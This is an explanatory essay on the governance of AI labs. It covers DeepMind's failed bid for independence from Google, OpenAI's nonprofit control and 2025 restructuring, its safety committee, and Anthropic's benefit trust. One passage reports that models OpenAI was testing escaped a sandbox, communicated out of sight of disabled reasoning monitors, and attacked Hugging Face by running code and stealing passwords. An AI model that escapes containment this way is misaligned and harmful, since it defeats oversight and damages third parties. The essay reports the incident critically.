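DeepMind was still valuable to Google. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, but pointed out that Google would rather have them at DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple. A patent on a training method is worth much less without the people who know how to improve it. AlphaGo also brought Google good publicity when the company was facing criticism over privacy and fake news.

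The threat had limits. One resignation hardly hurts a lab with hundreds of researchers, so a large group would have had to leave at about the same time. Anyone who left would have lost unvested shares and might have had to wait out a non-compete clause. The group would also have had to rewrite its software, because Google owned the old code. Hassabis could not openly organise a walkout either, because under English law a company director who recruits colleagues for a rival while still in the job is likely to breach his duties.

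Google could also give the founders and their staff financial reasons to stay. According to Metz and colleagues, it responded to the attempt to break away in 2017 by giving them higher salaries and more stock. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with all their money from the sale.

Delay probably suited Google better than either a deal or a refusal. A flat refusal might have prompted the departures Google feared. While the talks continued, loyal researchers had a reason to stay, and Google owned everything they invented. There is no public evidence that Google delayed deliberately, but the founders' position did not improve with time.

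### DeepMind Health

During these years Google took over DeepMind's health division, and two promises the lab had made to outsiders did not last. DeepMind had set up the division under Suleyman in February 2016. Its main product, Streams, warned doctors when a patient was getting worse. The work required confidential records from Britain's National Health Service, so Suleyman appointed an Independent Review Panel of well-known people from health care and technology. He also wrote that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google's accounts, products or services.

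Members of the panel could speak openly about what they found, but they could not stop anything. Its chairman, Julian Huppert, considered this openness more radical than ordinary corporate governance. One member, Mike Bracken, asked for the powers of a non-executive director, who sits on a company's board and votes. Suleyman scoffed at the idea, according to people who knew about the conversation. DeepMind told Hodson it did not recall this. Bracken resigned in December 2017.

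In November 2018 Google created its own health business and absorbed DeepMind's. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. It said that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent, and that the change did not allow Google to use the data in other products. In April 2019 Google broke up the panel that monitored DeepMind's health work, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*. Earlier that month Google had also cancelled a new outside council on AI ethics after an outcry over some of its members.

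Google's takeover of DeepMind's health work gave DeepMind's staff a good idea of how little an advisory panel could do when Google wanted something, although health was a sideline and the 2014 agreement covered only AGI.

### How the talks ended

In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the attempt to negotiate a more independent structure was over. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported this the next month, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. The founders had argued that no single company should control such a powerful technology. Google reportedly replied that a nonprofit structure made no sense after it had put so much money into the lab. Hassabis said that an ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Senior Google executives would hold most of the seats, whereas Alphabet's representatives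 would have held a third under the 3-3-3 plan.

One reason for the timing may be that DeepMind had lost its strongest supporter in Alphabet's leadership. Page had long been interested in AI, and his father had studied neural networks in the 1960s. Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019. Pichai, who had objected in 2016, took over that job as well and now had the final say.

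In 2021 Alphabet did give Hassabis a separate company, Isomorphic Labs, which works on drug discovery. This suggests that Alphabet had no general objection to independent subsidiaries, only to letting go of the research that its main business needed.

Mallaby and Reuters agree on the outline of this story but see Hassabis differently. Mallaby presents the campaign mainly as an attempt to protect a dangerous technology from commercial pressure. He spoke with Hassabis for more than 30 hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. That makes him a very good source for what Hassabis thought he was doing, though perhaps a less good one for how Google saw it.

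Reuters interviewed more than 30 current and former DeepMind employees and investors, and dozens of other people in the industry. Many of them also thought Hassabis wanted independence for the sake of safety, but some said he believed he was the scientist best suited to develop AI safely. Reuters concluded that his desire for control had at times cost Google money.

An episode from around 2019 makes it harder to accept safety as the whole explanation. Four people told Reuters that OpenAI's leaders proposed a pact to Hassabis: if either lab came close to AGI, it would tell the other, and the two would work together so that neither had to cut corners. Hassabis declined. He may have had good reasons, since each lab would have had to trust the other to report honestly, and Google might well have refused to share its research. Still, the pact addressed the danger of a race more directly than a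 new board for DeepMind would have.

Google did not deny that the talks on independence took place. Its spokesperson told Reuters that DeepMind had looked for the structure that best suited its goals, and that this naturally changed over time. The spokesperson did not mention that Google had imposed a different structure from the one DeepMind asked for.

### What DeepMind was free to do

DeepMind never got the legal independence it wanted, but for about nine years it had much freedom in practice. Google mostly let Hassabis choose the research. In 2019 Hodson found that Google had not interfered much outside health care. Hassabis said in a documentary released in 2024 that joining Google had let the lab run independently in London and do pure research without having to deal with products.

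Hassabis also promised $1 million of Google's money to the winner of AlphaGo's 2016 match in Seoul without getting Google's approval, according to a person familiar with the finances. Google paid, and the money went to charity after AlphaGo won. DeepMind also spent years on a project to apply AI to financial trading, which began with talks with the investment firm BlackRock and involved more than 20 researchers and engineers. In simulations the system sometimes beat the market, but Hassabis gave it little priority and the project faded away. A parent company determined to make money from the lab would probably have insisted on a proper trial.

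A small part of DeepMind worked on projects for Google during this period. One group applied the lab's research to Google's products, and in 2016 DeepMind said its algorithms had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by 40 per cent. Some insiders told Hodson that DeepMind exaggerated such results, because Google had already used algorithms for the same purpose.

DeepMind's freedom depended on Google's goodwill. Google could grant it at little risk while its search business was secure and AGI looked distant. Google's executives could withdraw it without breaking a contract, and they did so when they thought the company was in danger.

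### The merger with Google Brain

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers feared that people would ask a chatbot instead of using a search engine, and they declared a "code red". On 20 April 2023 Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as the latest step to keep Google from falling behind.

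Hassabis became head of the combined lab. In a memo that Google DeepMind published that day, he told staff that they would work closely with Google's product teams to deliver research and products to billions of people. A vice-president for products joined his leadership group. He also announced a Scientific Board, led by Koray Kavukcuoglu, to oversee the progress and direction of research. Five leaders from the lab and Google would choose its members. The memo did not mention outside members or a power to refuse Google anything.

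The merger gave Hassabis far more influence inside Google. He now ran the team that built the models for search and almost everything else. But he had to give up the separation he had fought for, because Google could hardly let the supplier of its most important technology set its own priorities. The next year Pichai moved more model-building work into the lab, along with researchers who studied responsible uses of AI. He announced these changes in a Google memo, *Building for our AI future*, and said he wanted to simplify decisions and speed up work.

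### Who oversees the lab now

Hassabis handed the lab to Kavukcuoglu in August 2026, as Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice-president who works in California and reports to Pichai. The lab therefore no longer has its own chief executive, as Nolan noted at the time.

Three DeepMind engineers regarded this as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend" (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Another said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that much of the leadership would stay in London and that the lab would keep separate leadership and autonomy in its research. Both accounts could be accurate, since Kavukcuoglu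 can be free to choose methods while Pichai decides what the lab is for.

By 2024, Google DeepMind's internal review bodies included a Responsibility and Safety Council, which checks projects against Google's published AI principles, and an AGI Safety Council under Shane Legg, which deals with extreme risks. The lab also has a Frontier Safety Framework, which lists model abilities, such as giving serious help with a cyberattack, that call for extra precautions. The review bodies have much more to do than the ethics board of 2015, because they examine real systems. But their known leaders all work for the company whose products they review. Pichai and Alphabet's board are above them, and Page and Sergey Brin, Google's other founder, together hold just over half of the shareholders' votes.

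Google can also change the principles that the council applies. In 2018, after its employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. DeepMind's researchers helped build Gemini, so the ban on military use that Hassabis described in 2015 no longer has any visible effect.

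More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider the Pentagon deal. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, called the limits in the contract "meaningless weasel words". Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety there for more than two years, resigned in June after months of trying to change the policy. Google kept the deal. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft had signed similar ones, so a researcher who objected had fewer other employers to choose from than in 2017.

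In May 2026 some of DeepMind's London staff began campaigning for union recognition, the first formal attempt to win it at a leading AI lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. Nolan reported that the two sides already disagreed about which employees the union should represent. Google said the process was at an early stage and that it would negotiate in good faith.

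If the talks fail, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order a company to bargain with a union that has enough support. An order would give the researchers what Hassabis never managed to get, a legal right that does not depend on Google's goodwill. But it would require Google to negotiate only about pay, hours and holidays, so Google could still sell Gemini to the Pentagon without asking the researchers.

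## A company controlled by a nonprofit: OpenAI

OpenAI started with a board that no owner could dismiss, something DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for. Its founders set up the lab in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation with no shareholders or parent company. The directors chose new directors, could vote each other out, and appointed the lab's head. Altman and Musk co-chaired the board.

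Only the state had authority over the board. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorney general can sue directors who misuse charitable money. California's attorney general has similar powers over charitable assets held in California. Neither official can choose the directors or tell the lab what to study.

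Donors had no votes either. But a donor can stop giving, and Musk supplied about a third of OpenAI's donations.

### Musk and the for-profit plan

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's leaders had realised that donations would not pay for AGI, and began to plan a for-profit company. They soon disagreed about who would control it. Musk set out his terms in an email that became public years later. As the main investor, he wanted the right to appoint four directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats elected by ordinary shareholders. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 people or more.

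The rules he proposed could have slowed that change. All but one of the existing directors would have had to agree before anyone could join the board or be voted off it. Any two directors could therefore have blocked an appointment or removal, so Musk's four could have protected one another indefinitely.

On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to both Musk and Altman. They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and reminded him that he had wanted OpenAI partly because he feared Hassabis might gain that sort of power. They told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk replied that he'd had enough and would give no more money until they committed to staying a nonprofit.

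Early in 2018 Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his electric car company. He thought only Tesla could realistically provide enough money to compete with Google. The others refused, and he left the board in February. OpenAI said publicly that his departure would avoid a conflict with Tesla's own AI work.

### A promise to stop competing

Two months later OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. Its most unusual promise was to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI's leaders made this promise because they worried that labs racing towards AGI would not leave enough time for safety. The Charter suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

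OpenAI's leaders decide whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI for OpenAI to stop and help it, and no other lab can demand that help. The promise also works best if one lab is clearly ahead. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, both rivals would be close enough to qualify, but OpenAI could reasonably say that neither would get there first. Altman said in 2026 that he expected to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he believes that, he is unlikely to conclude that OpenAI should stop and help another lab.

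The attorneys general of Delaware and California made the Charter part of their agreements with OpenAI in 2025. But Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers and campaigners who opposed OpenAI's plans to reorganise, says in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the promise doesn't legally bind the company because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation.

### The capped-profit company

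In March 2019, OpenAI set up a company under its nonprofit. Investors in the company had no vote on who ran it. The nonprofit's board kept what Not For Private Gain called "full management control" and could still dismiss the chief executive. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when the interests of investors and the mission conflicted.

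OpenAI also limited how much investors could earn. If an investor put in $I$, the cap was a multiple $m$, and the investor's share of the profits would otherwise have been $P$, then:

$$\text{investor receives} = \min(P,\; m \times I), \qquad \text{nonprofit receives the excess}$$

The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $4 billion, the other $3 billion would go to the nonprofit.

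Very few investments return 100 times the money, so in most cases the cap would not have limited investors' returns. It was meant for the case in which AGI produced more wealth than any company had ever earned. OpenAI set lower multiples for later investors, but in 2023 it reportedly agreed to let the cap rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would double it in less than four years.

The nonprofit's board also kept the right to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft's licence covered OpenAI's technology only up to that point. DeepMind's 2014 agreement with Google also depended on what counted as AGI, but at OpenAI it was at least clear who would decide.

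### Five days in November 2023

By the autumn of 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three directors had left that year, and the board had not replaced them.

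On Friday 17 November Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. They held four of the board's six votes, so they needed nobody else's approval. Microsoft, which had committed billions of dollars to the company, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

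The four directors gave almost no details about why they had dismissed Altman, a popular chief executive, and this was probably their worst mistake. Toner said the following year that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. Some employees might have taken the board's side if they had heard this on the day of the dismissal.

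By Monday Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. According to press reports, the directors had meanwhile asked Dario Amodei whether he would replace Altman and merge Anthropic with OpenAI, and he declined.

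Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the new members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

The staff's threat to leave for Microsoft was strong because Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models and owned the computers they ran on. OpenAI's researchers could have resumed much of their old work within weeks, whereas DeepMind's would have had to rewrite their software if they had left Google. OpenAI's staff were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company had collapsed. Nobody can say how much they signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman and how much out of self-interest.

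Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. That was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's purpose, because its directors had no duty to investors. But OpenAI's staff would have gone on building the same systems at Microsoft, under directors who answered to shareholders, and the nonprofit would have lost its influence over the technology.

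A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". He then rejoined the board.

### The plan to give up control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and fund charitable work in health care, education and science. As a minority shareholder, the nonprofit could not have chosen the company's directors. The attorneys general would also have lost most of their influence, because they supervise charities, not ordinary companies owned by shareholders.

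Press reports in January 2025 put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. The next month Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and the board refused. Musk may not have expected the board to accept, but his offer made it much harder for OpenAI to argue that $30 billion was a fair price for giving up control.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had been reviewing the plans since October 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also reviewing them. In May 2025, after what the Delaware Department of Justice calls "engagement and prompting" by both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

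OpenAI still meant to abolish the cap. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes the company's explanation that capped profits had made sense when a single AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. This is a weak argument for the nonprofit to accept. If competition keeps profits down, no investor will reach the cap, so it costs them nothing. The cap would take money from investors only if one company dominated, which OpenAI described as less likely. The better argument was that investors, especially in a stock market, dislike complicated shares.

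### What the nonprofit gave up and got

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation held 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, based on a value of $500 billion for the whole company.

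Everyone now owns ordinary shares with no limit on returns. Whether the Foundation got a good price depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Before the change, press reports put the nonprofit's share of profits below the caps at about 2 per cent. OpenAI has not published the caps, so suppose for illustration that investors and staff would have reached all of them once the company had paid out $2 trillion:

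| Total paid out | Nonprofit's share with the caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $40 billion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $3.04 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On these figures, the Foundation is far better off unless OpenAI pays out more than about $2.6 trillion. Above that amount it does worse, and the cap was meant for payouts that large. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Mowshowitz's argument that a fair price would have given the nonprofit over half of the shares.

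The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times as high after 15 years. That would take growth of about 17 per cent a year. OpenAI has not published how many shares the Foundation would get. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution might serve the public better. The Foundation's 26 per cent stake gives it the same reason, since delaying a product can lower the value of both.

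The nonprofit also lost its special right to govern AGI. Microsoft's licence no longer excludes AGI, and the Foundation can now influence AGI only through its power over directors and its say on safety.

### Who appoints the directors now

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a separate type of share, Class N. As long as it holds these shares, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time. The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to change the mission, sell most of the business, or create other shares that can vote for directors. These terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed the day before the change.

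Shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. With the shareholdings of October 2025, and the Foundation opposed, they would have needed the votes of Microsoft and about 84 per cent of the remaining shares to reach two-thirds. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. Shareholders could still put pressure on a director who cared too little about profit, but they would struggle to take over the board this way.

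| Period | Who chose the company's directors or managers | Who could dismiss them | Limit on investors' returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019: nonprofit | The nonprofit's directors, who also chose their own successors | The same directors | No investors |
| 2019–2025: capped-profit company | The nonprofit's directors | The nonprofit's directors | 100 times for the first investors, lower for later ones |
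| Plan of December 2024, never carried out | The company's shareholders | The company's shareholders | None |
| Since October 2025: public benefit corporation | The Foundation | The Foundation, or two-thirds of shareholders within limits | None |

The Foundation's directors still choose their own successors and can decide to give up the Class N shares. California must get at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or a serious reduction of its own rights, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal. The notice gives the state time to go to court but does not let it veto the proposal.

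### The rule on safety and security

Directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance its mission against shareholders' financial interests. When a decision concerns safety or security, however, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission.

Suppose a new model would earn $1 billion a month, and OpenAI's engineers want another month to fix a weakness that could help someone attack a power grid. The directors may not consider the lost income when deciding whether to wait, although they could consider income on an ordinary question, such as where to open an office. But the mission is broad, so a director who wanted to release the model could still argue that people would benefit from having it sooner, or that a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead.

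The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board and began in 2024. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and a contract gives it what the California Attorney General calls "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it. The chair cannot sit on the company's board, but can attend all its meetings and receives everything its directors get.

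Neither the contract nor the 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority is public, so outsiders don't know the exact limits of that authority. If OpenAI agreed to sell its models to an army, for example, the committee might treat the deal as a security question, or the company might treat it as a sale. It is also unclear whether the committee's authority covers lobbying against a safety law.

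### Directors with two jobs

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. They have to put the mission first when acting for the Foundation, but when acting for the company they also have to consider shareholders, except on safety and security. This overlap weakens the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's board, because most of the directors who would have to use it would lose their own seats on that board.

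Delaware therefore required at least two Foundation directors, including the chair of the safety committee, to be off the company's board within a year. OpenAI met this condition about seven weeks before the deadline, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano as a director on 9 September 2026. Christiano had led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021. He joined the safety committee and, like Kolter, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

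California's version, which has slightly different wording, calls for "at least one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit), in addition to Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read strictly, this required someone already on that board in 2025 to leave the company's board. OpenAI had also described the change as an existing director moving across. Instead it brought in a new person, Christiano, so nobody gave up a seat. California does not seem to have objected, and Christiano probably knows more about the risks than any director who might have moved.

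In July, OpenAI added David Vélez, who runs the Brazilian bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, to the boards of both the Foundation and the company. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked the appointments to a possible stock market listing in 2027. The Foundation now has 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. Christiano and Kolter can ask awkward questions and make their disagreement public by resigning, but the other nine directors can outvote them.

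A majority of the company's directors must also be independent. The board passes the narrowest test, because Altman is the only director who works for the company. But the board decides for itself whether a director has outside interests that matter. Nubank and BNY are customers of OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by campaigners critical of the company, Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. These interests make it harder to rely on the word "independent" alone, though they do not prove that anyone made a bad decision.

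In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He kept a part-time connection with the US government's AI testing centre, where he recuses himself from anything involving OpenAI.

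### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had accepted the money for a particular charitable purpose and had to keep to it. He said that turning the lab into a profitable business breached this trust and unjustly enriched the people who ran it. He wanted the court to reverse the change to a for-profit company, remove Altman from the board, and make the defendants pay a charity up to $150 billion.

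OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had given the money without conditions, and that the lab had needed investors to compete with Google DeepMind. They could also cite emails from 2017 in which Musk was willing to accept a for-profit company if he controlled it. In an April 2026 court filing, OpenAI (2026) noted that Musk had once asked the judge to block its plans because the attorneys general had not approved them and might never do so. By the time of the filing, both attorneys general had agreed not to object.

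That agreement provides only limited support. California promised not to object on condition that the information OpenAI had supplied was accurate and complete, and it reserved all its rights. It did not rule on what OpenAI had promised Musk.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of evidence, a jury in Oakland took about two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had helped OpenAI to breach a trust. The jury did not decide whether that trust had existed.

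The time limit was three years, so Musk had to show, roughly, that he could not have known of the alleged breach before the summer of 2021. That was difficult because OpenAI had announced its capped-profit company in March 2019, and Musk had emailed Altman at the time asking him to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it. His best argument was that OpenAI was then a nonprofit with a small profit-making arm and only later became something different.

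The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that Musk called the decision "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact with substantial evidence behind it. There appears to have been no ruling on an appeal by early December 2026. A successful appeal might only give Musk another trial.

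### The first year of the new rules

The trial produced the best evidence so far that the safety committee uses its power. Kolter testified that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company had not resisted. He did not say which models were delayed or for how long, so it is hard to tell whether the committee stopped something dangerous or asked for a few more days of testing.

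A more serious test came in the summer. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review published in September, described how models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, a closed computer system meant to keep them off the internet. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, running code on its servers, stealing internal passwords and copying private software.

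OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June, but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests three days later. Monitors that read the models' written reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and realised this only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

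Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee had heard about the earlier warnings. The committee has authority over developing models as well as releasing them, so it could have asked how OpenAI contained them during tests. But both formal interventions Kolter described delayed models, and he spoke of a final review before release. If the committee does most of its work at that stage, it will miss accidents that happen while a model is still inside the lab.

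The committee also seems to have little help. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. At the trial Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about who does safety research, and in that sense he was right, but it is an odd description of the Foundation, because its committee can stop the company from releasing a model.

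The critics' other main complaint is about the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough. OpenAI had last revised it in April 2025, before the reorganisation, so it did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. The company had also promised to add safeguards for the most dangerous class of models before building one. It then judged that its next model, Astra, had reached that class in cyberattacks, but the framework did not yet include the safeguards. OpenAI did slow some of its training and promised new safeguards in August, which suggests its staff took the danger seriously once they saw it.

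OpenAI defends its structure partly by arguing that it still does more for the mission than anyone else's. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, called it "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry" and argued that the company's commercial success would pay for the Foundation's charitable work. OpenAI also had the safety committee oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and then added Christiano to the committee. The critics accept that the 2025 agreement was much better than the 2024 plan, and they rated OpenAI as compliant, or presumed it to be, on most of the conditions.

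*OpenAI Report Card* marked the rule on safety and security as "potentially noncompliant". This may be too harsh, because an engineer can misjudge a risk without thinking about shareholders. Proving a breach would require knowing why OpenAI kept the tests running, which official investigators may find out. California has opened an investigation into the attack, according to the report card, and in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on OpenAI's safety incidents and safeguards as part of a consumer protection inquiry.

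The next likely change is a stock market listing, which OpenAI has ruled out for 2026 (Curry, 2026, *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay*). A listing would not by itself remove the Class N shares. But people who buy OpenAI's shares will want to know how often a committee they can't elect might stop a product, and the company will have to disclose something about a contract it has so far kept private.

### The Foundation's money

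The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million. By the end of the year it had $167 billion and was the largest charity in the United States, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of this was the paper value of its stake in OpenAI, with $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. That year it gave about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations.

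That is about 0.025 per cent of its assets, though the Foundation received its shares only two months before the year ended. It has promised $25 billion for health research and for what it calls AI resilience, which means protecting people and institutions from harm caused by AI. It has given no timetable for the whole sum. In March 2026 it made its first full-time appointments and said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, runs the work on resilience. The Foundation still had no chief executive of its own in September.

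American law requires most private foundations to spend about 5 per cent of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is a different kind of charity, so the rule does not apply to it, but at that rate it would spend more than $8 billion a year. A new organisation could easily waste money if it grew that fast. But if Altman is right about how soon AGI will arrive, research on resilience is worth much more now than it will be in ten years.

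To spend on that scale, the Foundation would have to sell shares or borrow against them. It could sell without losing its right to appoint directors, because that right comes from the Class N shares. But it would then have fewer votes to protect a director whom the other shareholders wanted to remove.

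## A company overseen by a trust and its founders: Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI while its nonprofit board had full control. Dario Amodei led OpenAI's research until he resigned in December 2020. His sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah left at about the same time, and the seven started Anthropic in early 2021.

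Amodei has said in several interviews that the group left because they were convinced that language models would keep improving as they grew, and that somebody had to work on making them safe at the same time. He also said that it was unproductive to keep arguing with other people about the direction of their company, and better to leave with colleagues he trusted. Some press accounts put more weight on the group's distrust of Sam Altman. These explanations overlap, since people who trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle safety well would have had much less reason to leave.

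*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) helps explain why someone who fears AI might start another lab. Amodei writes that he was once unsure whether to work in the field at all, but decided that the danger depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. On that view, it matters a great deal who controls a lab and whether they stay careful once it is worth a fortune.

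The founders registered Anthropic in Delaware as a public benefit corporation rather than a nonprofit because they meant to raise money from investors.

### What the directors must balance

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit, the public benefit and the interests of the people affected, even when a decision concerns safety. They may therefore consider the income the company would lose by holding a model back, whereas OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission on safety questions.

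The law protects almost any balance the directors choose if they inform themselves, have no personal interest in the decision, and reach a result that a sensible person could approve. They would probably be safe from a lawsuit whether they delayed a model for six months at great cost or released it at once.

Shareholders can sue over the balance only if together they own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's private valuation of May 2026, 2 per cent was worth about $19 billion. Since the listing in November, about 24,000 shares, valued at the offer price, have been enough.

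Few shareholders will have much reason to sue Anthropic to enforce its public benefit. Variant's *AI Governance*, an essay from an investment firm, notes that a shareholder who wins such a case gets an order for the company to change course, but no money. No court has held a company to its public benefit in the 15 years since the first benefit corporation law, partly because most companies describe their mission too broadly for anyone to prove a breach. Variant suggests that a lab should promise something a court could measure, such as releasing its most capable models only after a named safety test. Anthropic's promise of "responsible development" is much harder to measure.

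### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Public benefit status lets directors put the mission ahead of profit, but shareholders can still elect directors who won't. When Anthropic introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it listed three ways in which company law pushes directors to favour shareholders. Shareholders elect and dismiss directors, only shareholders can sue them, and companies often pay them in stock. The trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect and dismiss most of the company's directors.

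Anthropic's argument for the trust starts with externalities, the effects of a deal on people outside it. A customer who thinks Claude is too expensive can go elsewhere, but the victim of a cyberattack that Claude helped to plan may never have dealt with Anthropic and so has no contract to protect them. Anthropic argued that ordinary company law serves the public worse as such effects grow, and it expected AI's effects to be larger than those of any earlier product.

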